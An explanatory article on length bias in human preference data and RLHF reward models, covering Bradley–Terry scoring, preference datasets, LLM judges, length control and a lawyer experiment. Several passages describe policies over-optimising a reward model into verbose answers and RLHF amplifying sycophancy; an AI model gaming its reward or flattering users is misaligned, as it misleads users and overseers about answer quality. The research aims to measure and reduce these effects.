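# Human annotators' preference for longer answers and length bias in reward models

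## How human preferences become a reward, and what length bias means

Length bias is the tendency to favour an answer for being longer when the extra length adds nothing useful. Both people and the scoring models that developers build from people's choices can have it. Researchers use the term mostly when studying chatbots, because of how developers train them. After a language model has learned to write from a large body of text, developers tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they chose. Chatbots tuned this way have a reputation for wordiness, and researchers disagree about the cause. People may simply like long answers, or the training may exaggerate a mild preference for them.

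*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still describes RLHF as a popular method, although developers now mix human comparisons with comparisons by AI models. The proportions used for the newest chatbots are unknown, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### From a choice to a score

RLHF uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person chose. Annotators are people a company pays or recruits to make these choices. Visitors to public comparison sites such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) make similar choices unpaid and are usually called voters. Developers collect choices because judging answers is easier than writing them. For example, most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they couldn't write the better one themselves.

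OpenAI (2022) described its version of the process in the post introducing ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). OpenAI then took messages the model had written, sampled several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank the results. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train the chatbot further, and repeated the process several times.

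The label on a preference pair records only which answer the annotator chose. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct; it only has to be preferred to the alternative shown. The label also omits how strong the preference was. Some annotation forms offer eight grades, from "A is far better" to "B is far better" with no option for a tie, but developers reduce the grade to a win or loss before training. An annotator who could hardly tell two answers apart and chose the longer one because of its length therefore produces the same label as one who found the longer answer far more useful.

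A reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a person picks A. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

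The scores start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

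Only the differences between scores affect which answer a reward model predicts people will prefer. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as 1.5 and 0.5, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Each score also has to combine everything that influenced the annotator into one number. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a single score combines.

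In the last step the language model itself changes. In this role it goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (OpenAI used one named proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because a policy that chases scores without restraint can drift into strange text, developers subtract a charge for moving away from the starting point:

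r(answer) − λ × log(probability now / probability at the start)

The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number λ sets its strength. With λ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. The change is still worthwhile if the answer scores more than 0.23 points above the alternatives. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour, including the length of its answers. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the pairs still determine which answers the policy learns to favour.

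### When a preference for the longer answer is a bias

If annotators pick the longer answer in more than half of all pairs, they are not necessarily biased, because the extra length may make an answer better by covering an exception, showing the working or warning of a side effect. In a toy pair from Lambert, one answer reads "Paris." The other also says that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The imagined annotator picks the second, and the label records that choice but not the reason for it. Whether the choice shows good judgement depends on what the user wanted. Someone filling in a crossword needs one word, while a child writing a school report may be glad of the extra facts.

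Some definitions of length bias separate length from quality. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) define it as higher scores for longer answers that are no more informative than the shorter ones. They count a preference for a longer answer as length bias if that answer is worse, but not if it is better. Fein and colleagues use correctness instead of informativeness, and require only that length not affect the score when correctness stays the same. By their definition, a model that gives a correct answer a lower score because of its length is also biased, though most writers use the term only for favouring longer answers.

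*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition. It treats an answer as a set of measurable features, such as length, politeness and hedging, and calls a feature spurious if it carries no further information about the answer's true quality once the prompt and all the other features are known. The definition is relative to a particular collection of answers, which seems right, since going from 20 words to 200 may add substance while going from 200 to 2,000 may add only padding (words with no further useful content). But it classes each feature as either spurious or relevant, and length does not fit neatly into either class. The paper acknowledges that length stands in for several things at once. The definition will tend to class length as relevant wherever it correlates with quality, even if annotators also reward some padding.

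Ordinary answers don't allow the effect of length to be separated from that of content. Kim and colleagues argue that the two vary together in natural text, since a writer asked for a longer answer usually changes the content as well. They therefore use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. They add or remove filler and repetition while preserving the meaning, then check whether the answer's ranking against a rival flips. If it flips in more than half of these rewrites, they attribute the original preference to length. The method depends on the quality of the rewriting, because a padded version that explains a step more clearly has also gained content.

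### Labels, scores and answers

Writers often use "length bias" for three different quantities. The first is the skew toward longer answers in the human labels. Its simplest measure is the longer-answer rate, the share of preference pairs in which the person chose the longer answer, and a rate of 50% means no skew. The second is the skew toward longer answers in the reward model's scores, commonly measured by the reward–length correlation. This is usually calculated among several answers to one prompt because scores for different prompts are not comparable. The third is the increase in the average length of the policy's answers from before optimisation to after, measured in words or in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

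Annotators' preference rate and a reward model's reward–length correlation are in different units, so comparing them directly can make the model seem to exaggerate the preference when it doesn't. Suppose annotators see pairs in which one answer is 100 words longer and no other difference favors either answer, and they choose the longer one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 0.2 reproduces this rate, because σ(0.2) is about 0.55. Suppose a reward model fitted to these choices adds exactly 0.2 points for every 100 words. Among answers to one prompt, its scores rise linearly with length, so the reward–length correlation is 1.0 and the longer answer always scores higher. Yet for pairs 100 words apart, the model predicts a 55% preference for the longer answer, the same rate as the annotators'.

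A reward model or policy amplifies length bias when it favours longer answers more strongly than the human annotators did. As the invented case shows, a fair test of a reward model compares how often it predicts people will choose the longer answer with how often they actually chose it in the same pairs. Counting how often the longer answer gets the higher score will make even a model that predicts these rates accurately seem to exaggerate the preference for length.

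Growth in the length of the policy's answers is even harder to interpret. The starting model's answers may have been too short, in which case some growth is desirable. A reward model can also favor length heavily while the policy's answers barely get longer, if a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

Length bias can also appear in a reward model when the annotators have none. If the longer answer in every pair is also the more complete one, annotators who care only about completeness will always choose the longer answer. A reward model that scores completeness and one that counts words would both fit these labels. The two would disagree only about long, empty answers, which the data set does not contain, so adding more pairs of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many different reward functions fit the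 same preference data, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

### Who or what OpenAI and later researchers blamed

The dispute goes back at least to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when OpenAI acknowledged that the system was often too verbose and overused certain phrases. OpenAI gave two causes. One was bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The other was "well-known over-optimization issues", citing a 2020 paper on learning to summarise and a 2022 paper on over-optimised reward models. OpenAI gave no figures for either cause and did not say which mattered more. On its account, trainers responded to how comprehensive an answer looked, which may or may not have matched the content.

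In over-optimisation, according to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course, the reward model's score and the user's satisfaction both rise early in training, but later the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. The lecture gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, but an over-optimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts too.

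Later researchers weighed the two causes differently. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, attribute verbosity largely to human raters' preference for longer responses, while Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, identify reward models as the dominant source. In both accounts, a preference for length passes from people's choices through the reward model into the policy, so the positions are closer than they sound. Kim and colleagues cover both causes when they write that RLHF often "inherits and amplifies" the biases in preference data.

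If training amplifies whatever preference for length annotators supply, there may be no good way to divide responsibility for length bias between the annotators and the training, because removing either the preference or the amplification would remove most of the effect. The reason annotators prefer longer answers still matters a great deal. Training could amplify a justified preference for complete answers just as well as a taste for padding. If the preference is justified, better annotators would change little, and the fix would have to be made in the reward model or the optimiser.

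### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Counting how often people choose the longer answer doesn't show whether they are biased toward length, because they may choose it for its content or just because it is longer. A cleaner test is to show annotators counterfactual pairs, which contain the same answer with and without padding. If they choose the padded version more than half the time, the bias is present in human preferences before any model is trained on them. If they are indifferent to padding or dislike it, then a high rate of choosing longer answers in ordinary data mostly reflects fuller content.

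Researchers can compare a reward model with people by giving both the same pairs of answers. If the model predicts a stronger preference for padding than people show, it acquired the excess during training. Researchers can also change only the balance of the labels, for instance by discarding pairs until the longer answer wins exactly as often as the shorter one. If a reward model trained on the remaining pairs still scores longer answers higher, the overall lean in the labels cannot be the whole cause. A fall in the correlation between length and score would be harder to interpret, because this method discards pairs in which people had good reasons to prefer the longer answer along with pairs in which they had bad ones.

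The remaining factor is the optimiser. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) separates the optimiser's effect from the reward's in the case of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, and the same approach can be applied to length. The paper first holds the reward fixed and examines how stronger optimisation changes the policy's behaviour, then examines how bias in the labels affects the reward. For length, the first step means training several policies against one reward model with different values of λ. If weaker penalties produce longer answers that people judge to be no better, the optimiser has been exploiting a bias towards length that was already in the scores.

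## How often people choose the longer answer: preference datasets and public votes

In most of the preference data that researchers have measured, people choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one. The difference is usually small, and in some datasets the chosen answers are shorter on average.

### Three collections labelled by people

In 2022, Anthropic published HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a widely used dataset of human preferences. It has about 169,000 pairs, each with one conversation and two alternative final replies. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen reply was on average 2.87 words, or about 16 characters, longer than the rejected one. Most pairs differ very little in length, but a few differ a lot.

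A gap of under three words sounds negligible, but the longer-answer rate behind it could still be noticeable. Suppose the two replies differ by d words, and the longer one wins with probability p however large the difference is. Then:

average gap = (2p − 1) × d

To work out how often people chose the longer reply from the average length gap between chosen and rejected replies, we also need to know how much the replies typically differ in length. With an average gap of 2.87 words, the longer reply wins 64% of the time if replies typically differ by 10 words, 55% if they differ by 30, and only 51% if they differ by 100.

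The HH-RLHF average also combines conversations where annotators judged which reply was more helpful with others where they judged which was less harmful. In the harmlessness comparisons, a short refusal can beat a long, dangerous answer, so the average could understate any preference for longer replies in the helpfulness comparisons.

In one pair that Oprea and Bâra print, a user says they feel much better when drunk. The rejected reply, at 20 words, welcomes the user's drinking and asks how they feel without it. The chosen reply, at 50 words, suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of a drink. An annotator could easily prefer the longer reply without caring about length.

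Oprea and Bâra also tested how well length predicts the choices. A reward model given only the text scored the chosen reply higher in 72% of pairs. Adding the reply's length separately raised this to 75%. Adding a toxicity score raised it more, to 78%, and adding four features together raised it to 83%. The three-point gain from length probably understates its predictive value, because the text already gives the model a rough measure of length.

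Two other projects used paid annotators and recorded more about how the annotators worked. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) employed 29 professional annotators, all with degrees, to rank answers to Chinese prompts for *CHEEMS*. Each annotator made about 40 three-way comparisons a day and could look up facts. Their rankings make up CheemsBench, a test for reward models, and part of the CheemsPreference training set.

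*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. The annotators worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities, and judged the answers on smartphones. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their choices were fairly stable, as the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time when the researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs with the answers swapped.

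| Collection | Year | Who judged | Comparisons | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, measured by Oprea and Bâra | 2022 | People recruited by Anthropic | 169,350 | Chosen replies 2.87 words longer |
| PARIKSHA, by Watts and colleagues | 2024 | Karya workers, three per pair | 21,690 | Longer answers win slightly more often |
| CheemsBench, prompts from public datasets, by Wen and colleagues | 2025 | Professional annotators | 7,838 | Chosen answers 16.5 characters shorter |
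| CheemsBench, prompts from real users | 2025 | Professional annotators | 9,762 | Chosen answers 9.5 characters shorter |
| CheemsPreference, human-labelled part | 2025 | Professional annotators | 37,618 | Chosen answers 7.3 characters longer |

Character counts in Chinese and English aren't comparable, since a Chinese character usually carries far more information than an English letter. The three Chinese gaps are between 2% and 4% of the answer's length.

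The table leaves out labels written by AI models. It also leaves out pairs taken from question-and-answer sites, which may not match what annotators would choose. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on existing datasets and tested them against their own annotators' choices. A model trained on pairs from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, matched those choices in only 46% of comparisons for public prompts and 49% for users' prompts, slightly worse than guessing. A model trained on pairs from the mathematics site of Stack Exchange matched 75% and 72%, about as good as one trained on HH-RLHF.

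### When one answer is much longer

People's preference for the longer answer doesn't keep growing with the difference in length. In the Chinese data, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though Wen and colleagues note that neither tendency was very pronounced. In the Indian data, the preference for the longer answer grew with the difference up to about 100 words and then weakened.

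With a bend like this, the longer answer can win more than half the time even when the chosen answers are shorter on average. Suppose that in 80 of 100 made-up pairs, the answers differ by 20 words and the longer one wins 48 times. In the other 20 pairs, they differ by 200 words and the longer one wins 9 times. The longer answer wins 57% of the time overall, but the chosen answers are 0.8 words shorter on average because the few large differences affect the average most. The longer answer could therefore have won more than half the time in CheemsBench too, although the chosen answers there are shorter on average.

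The poor quality of the longest answers may explain the bend just as well as readers losing patience. Watts and colleagues capped answers at 300 words and suspect that the much longer ones contained gibberish, because many models write poorly in Indian languages. Similarly, some of the models behind the Chinese data mixed languages or produced garbled text.

How the Chinese collections were built fits this explanation. The researchers used automatic rules to remove abnormally long answers from CheemsPreference before annotation, but for CheemsBench they relied on annotators to discard answers containing a lot of meaningless text. Chosen answers were slightly longer than rejected ones in CheemsPreference and slightly shorter in CheemsBench. A few very long, poor answers would produce that pattern, although the two collections also differ in other ways. With models that write fluently at any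 length, the preference for longer answers might weaken only at much greater lengths, or not at all.

Longer-answer rates are also hard to compare across datasets because annotators' preference for the longer answer weakens when the difference in length is extreme. The same annotators could choose the longer answer 60% of the time in one set of answers and 50% in another, just because the second set contained more extreme differences in length.

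### People and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to choose between answers in place of a person. Developers use LLM judges because they are cheap. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, paid about $0.05 per judgement by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with an estimated $0.75 for a person. If LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do, training on their labels will add length bias beyond what human labels would introduce.

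Saito and colleagues first had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers, with each pair presented in both orders. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers point out that this doesn't establish a bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

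The researchers therefore turned to HH-RLHF, which includes human choices they could compare with GPT-4's. GPT-4 often agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. On a measure of this difference, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did.

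Even if GPT-4 chose the longer reply exactly as often as people do, it would agree with them more often when they chose the longer reply than when they chose the shorter one. Suppose people choose the longer reply in 60 of 100 pairs, GPT-4 also chooses it in 60, and both choose it in 48. Agreement is then 80% where people chose the longer reply. In the other 40 pairs, GPT-4 chooses the longer reply 12 times, so agreement is 70%. This ten-point gap comes entirely from ordinary disagreement combined with a shared preference for longer replies. Such a gap is evidence that GPT-4 prefers longer replies more than people do only when it is larger than the human preference would produce by itself.

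The Chinese data offer a more direct comparison. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labelled most of CheemsPreference, and its chosen answers were 64 characters (16%) longer than its rejected ones, even though its prompt told it not to let length affect its verdict. In the part that people labelled, the difference was about 2%. The researchers randomised the order of the answers, so GPT-4o's tendency to favour the later answer doesn't explain the gap. People and GPT-4o mostly judged different prompts, but the answers came from similar sets of models and had similar average lengths.

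Wen and colleagues then discarded some of GPT-4o's labels until the longer answer won exactly as often as the shorter one. A reward model trained on the balanced labels agreed with the human annotators more often, with accuracy rising from 77.8% to 79.0% on public prompts and from 74.3% to 76.8% on users' prompts. This would be expected if GPT-4o favoured longer answers more than people did.

Filtering the labels with a reward model trained on human choices worked even better, giving 83.7% and 82.1%. Also balancing the lengths changed almost nothing, perhaps because the filter had already removed most of the excess. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

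In PARIKSHA, by contrast, the Karya workers favoured the longer answer slightly more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words. This comparison between people and GPT-4 is the better matched, since both judged the same 21,690 pairs with similar instructions.

The disagreement may come from the annotators' backgrounds and how well the judge knew the language. Most of the Karya workers who gave feedback had never worked with chatbot answers, whereas the Chinese annotators were trained professionals whose work was checked in several rounds. Inexperienced readers may rely more on length, though nobody tested this.

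GPT-4 also seems to have been a poor judge of some of the Indian-language answers. When annotators judged that both answers in a pair contained made-up information, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. People declared more ties in general, so how ties are treated could affect a comparison this close.

Other tests have looked at which answers model judges favour when people had no preference. *AudioJudge* (2025) took spoken versions of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, and gave pairs that had been rated as ties to several models that can process speech. All the models favoured the longer recording. The tied answers may still have differed slightly in quality, but that would explain the result only if the longer ones tended to be better.

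*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five more recent text judges and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o also marked down answers expanded with filler. Results for GPT-4 in 2023 therefore do not reliably predict how today's judges treat length.

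Saito and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may have learned their preference for longer answers from people. If GPT-4's training data favoured longer answers, as HH-RLHF does, GPT-4 could have learned to use length as a shortcut for picking the preferred answer. Its stronger preference for length on HH-RLHF would then be an example of amplification. But the researchers couldn't check what GPT-4 had been trained on, and they left the cause open.

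### Estimating the preference at equal length

Length control tries to estimate what people would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. The usual way is to add length to the Bradley–Terry formula. When the aim is to rank chatbots, each chatbot gets one overall strength, s, instead of each answer getting its own score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × (length of A − length of B))

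The number γ (gamma) measures how much each extra unit of length helps. Researchers fit γ and the strengths to the recorded choices, just as they fit a reward model's scores. They then set the difference in length to zero to get the length-controlled preference.

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, and its answers are about 100 words longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to σ(0.41). If γ is 0.2 per 100 words, length accounts for 0.2 of the 0.41, and the difference in the chatbots' strengths accounts for the other 0.21. The length-controlled win rate is σ(0.21), or about 55%, so controlling for length removes about half of A's ten-point lead over an even split.

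The same method can account for formatting by adding terms for the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Long answers tend to have more of these, so without the extra terms, a preference for lists would look like a preference for length.

Correcting for length changes a ranking only if some chatbots write longer answers than others. In *AudioJudge*, the preference for longer recordings did little harm to the ranking, and one model's results still had a correlation above 0.9. The preference mostly affected close pairs and didn't favour any particular chatbot. A judge can therefore be biased in individual comparisons and still rank chatbots in nearly the right order.

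The formula also needs each chatbot's answers to vary in length. If A's answers were always exactly 100 words longer than B's, votes between the two couldn't show whether A was winning because it was stronger or because its answers were longer. Comparisons with other chatbots could help, but only if length had the same effect in those comparisons.

That assumption is doubtful because, with a single γ, each extra 100 words always adds the same amount, which doesn't fit a preference that weakens or reverses at large differences in length. A more flexible curve would help, but Saito and colleagues found that the curve for GPT-4 differed even among their three creative prompts. They concluded that it is hard to adjust for length afterwards without knowing the curve for the specific prompt.

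A length coefficient also depends on the set of answers used to estimate it. Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's reliance on length by the weight length gets in the best linear approximation of the model's scores, and that weight can change with the set of answers even when the model stays the same. Coefficients estimated from human votes also depend on the answers, so one estimated from short factual answers is weak evidence about essays.

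More seriously, the formula can attribute the effect of useful content to length, and length control would then penalise a chatbot for being thorough. A length-controlled ranking is useful for checking whether a lead depends on wordiness, but it isn't a ranking by quality alone.

Balancing the labels, as Wen and colleagues did with GPT-4o's labels, has the same problem. Balancing the counts also doesn't change the size of the length differences, so the chosen answers can still be longer on average.

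### Other reasons a longer answer may win

Longer answers differ from shorter ones in many ways that people care about. Watts and colleagues read through some of their data and found that people preferred friendly answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples to explain the point. Examples make an answer longer, so annotators who like them will often choose the longer answer.

Which model wrote the answer also matters. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B did best in most of the Indian languages, while several smaller models, including Llama-2 7B, consistently ranked at the bottom. The researchers compared every pair of models on every prompt, so many comparisons were between a strong model and a weak one. If the strong models also wrote more, the longer answer would win more than half the time even if annotators ignored length.

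Comparing answers from a single model would remove this problem. Saito and colleagues did this in their first experiment, but only GPT-4 judged the answers. Repeating the experiment with human annotators would be fairly cheap and would improve on most of the existing counts.

An answer's length can also correlate with how far it agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to online posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Annotators would therefore tend to choose longer answers here if they value honest criticism and shorter ones if they like to be agreed with.

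Public votes have the added problem that voters write their own prompts. PARIKSHA fixed 20 questions per language in advance, so every model answered the same ones. On a public site, people who ask for a travel article may differ from people who ask for the date of an event, and the two groups may want different things from an answer.

The type of prompt also limits how much length can matter. Saito and colleagues used only creative prompts partly because answers in their other categories varied too little in length. If a public site attracted more requests for essays, voters could choose the longer answer more often even if their tastes hadn't changed.

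## Experiments that change an answer's length

Researchers can better separate the effects of length and content by changing the length of one answer in a pair and checking whether people change their choice. Counts of choices alone can't separate the two. A 2026 experiment used this method with practising lawyers and chatbot answers. Older research on essay marking and persuasion suggests why the lawyers chose as they did.

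### Lawyers who judged the same pairs twice

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether lawyers judge legal writing better by comparing two answers or by scoring each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to an opponent's brief, from a collection compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. They told Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness. The 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, made 1,530 comparisons and could not declare a tie.

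The lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. But Claude also wrote longer answers when told to write better ones. Excellent answers were typically about 1.4 times as long as good ones and twice as long as intermediate ones. In 99.3% of pairs the longer answer was also the higher-level one, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have made almost the same choices as one who judged quality well. A reward model trained on these comparisons would have only about ten pairs from which to learn to distinguish quality from length.

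To separate length from level, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer as it was and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with this target:

target length = 2 × (length of excellent answer) − (length of original weaker answer)

If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker answer had to have about 3,000, so that it was 1,000 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 1,000 words shorter. The researchers accepted a new version only if its length was within 5% of the target. Each lawyer then judged their earlier pairs again, with the two answers in random order, until the researchers had 300 judgments.

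The excellent answer's win rate was 70.3% when it was the longer one and 43.7% when the weaker answer was longer, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). The lawyers therefore chose the longer answer more often than not in both cases, including about 56% of the time when it was the weaker one.

### How much of the preference goes with length

Yang and colleagues split the excellent answer's advantage into two parts with a simple model:

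original lengths: p = 0.5 + Q + L

reversed lengths: p = 0.5 + Q − L

Here p is the excellent answer's win rate, L is the part of its advantage associated with being longer, and Q is the part that comes from everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L but doesn't change Q. L is therefore half the difference between the two win rates, (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 points. Their average, 57.0%, is the win rate the model predicts for answers of equal length, so Q is 57.0 − 50, or 7.0 points.

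| Comparison | Judgments | Win rate, original lengths | Win rate, reversed lengths | L | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 points | 4.6 points |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 points | 7.0 points |

Under this model, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above an even split, or about 66%. The 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. Length's share could be from 44% to 94%. These intervals may be too narrow, because they allow for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for many judgments being about the same task.

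The model adds percentages, whereas a reward model adds scores, but this makes little difference here. Converted to Bradley–Terry scores, the two win rates are 0.86 and −0.25. Splitting those the same way gives 0.56 for length and 0.30 for everything else, so length's share is 65%.

The symmetry assumption matters much more. It requires that being longer help the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that only length change when Claude writes the new version. The second condition is unlikely to hold. Claude had to make a typical intermediate answer about three times as long and was instructed not to pad, so some of the added text was probably useful. Yang and colleagues warn that the longer versions may contain more analysis, and they don't treat L as a measure of length bias.

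Suppose the new versions were better on content, so that Q shrank from 12 points to 2. An L of 8.3 would then fit both win rates, because 50 + 12 + 8.3 is 70.3 and 50 + 2 − 8.3 is 43.7. Length would account for 41% of the original advantage instead of 66%. If length had no effect at all, Q must have gone from 20.3 points to −6.3, which means the lawyers preferred the content of the supposedly weaker answers. That is conceivable for an answer by the same model that is 50% longer. If the new versions were instead repetitive, Q grew, and the true L is larger than 13.3.

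The rubric scores give some idea of how much more the longer answers contained to begin with. On alternate tasks, the lawyers scored answers one at a time against criteria that legal experts had written for each task. The researchers examined five of these rubrics and found that 80% of the items matched the six qualities Claude had varied, most often completeness. Yet excellent answers scored hardly better than intermediate ones, despite being twice as long. On a given criterion, the excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% of comparisons, fewer in 10.5% and the same number in the rest.

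This makes it less likely that the lawyers preferred the longer answers purely for their content, but doesn't rule that out, since lawyers may value strategy or persuasiveness that is hard to write into a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, also notes that the rubrics had not been validated against graded answers.

A comparison group would have made the experiment more conclusive. All 12 lawyers had seen the excellent answers before, and the weaker answers were new as well as longer. If some lawyers had judged new versions of the weaker answers at the original length, the researchers could have measured the effect of repeating the excellent answers and regenerating the weaker ones without a change in length. Adding filler to the original weaker answers, as Kim and colleagues do for reward models, would have kept the content closer to constant.

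### Which answer is longer, and by how much

The size of the difference in length seems to have mattered less than its direction. Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four groups by the gap in words. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of the time when the gap was under about 340 words, 67.1% and 70.7% in the next two groups, and 65.7% when the gap was more than about 960 words. They found no reliable trend. The win rate could easily have risen with the gap even if the lawyers ignored length, because the largest gaps were probably mostly between excellent and intermediate answers, which also differed most in level.

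The reversed pairs fit this less well. L was 15.8 points against intermediate answers and 9.6 against good ones, where the differences in length were smaller. With only 12 lawyers, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The lawyers' preference for the longer answer did not grow at large length gaps. In the Chinese and Indian preference data, annotators' preference for the longer answer also weakened when the gap was extreme, possibly because weak models had produced garbled text. Bad writing is a less likely explanation for the lawyers' preferences, because the gaps in *JudgmentBench* went up to 3,171 words and Claude Opus 4.6 writes fluent English at any of these lengths.

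If people mostly notice which answer is longer, not how much longer, a length adjustment of a fixed amount per word will tend to correct too little when the difference in length is small and too much when it is large.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Length can also affect whether people believe an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 179 people online and gave each 40 questions that a language model had already answered. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. Separate groups saw explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

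The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones had no word limit, short ones used as few words as possible, and bare ones stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers had the model answer before it wrote any explanation, so length did not affect whether the answer was correct.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the results fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short explanations against none. Anything above 10 counts as strong evidence.

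The added text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer a higher probability of being correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare ones, where guessing would give 50%. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that the two rates don't differ. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher in about 75% or more of such pairs.

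It is reasonable to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons, but the models could give reasons just as readily for wrong answers, and most participants didn't know enough to spot the errors. In the multiple-choice tests, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in only a third of cases. Steyvers and colleagues also told participants in the GPT-4o group not to look anything up, and annotators who can check facts may be less easily persuaded. Because the long explanations contained real reasoning, the experiment doesn't show that padding would have had the same effect.

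### Essay markers and the choice of yardstick

Education researchers have argued about length for much longer, because examiners tend to give long essays high marks. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most correlations between length and marks were between 0.5 and 0.7. Long essays partly deserve their high marks, because a student needs space to develop an argument, and writing a lot of English in half an hour is a sign of skill.

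They first analysed 2,389 English essays by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. Trained raters at the American testing company ETS had marked the essays from 0 to 5. The students' proficiency in English was judged from their grades, reading and listening tests, and their own opinion of their writing. Proficiency and background details such as gender together explained 38% of the variation in marks, and word count explained a further 24%. The raters may have been rewarding length as such, or some writing skill that the proficiency measures missed.

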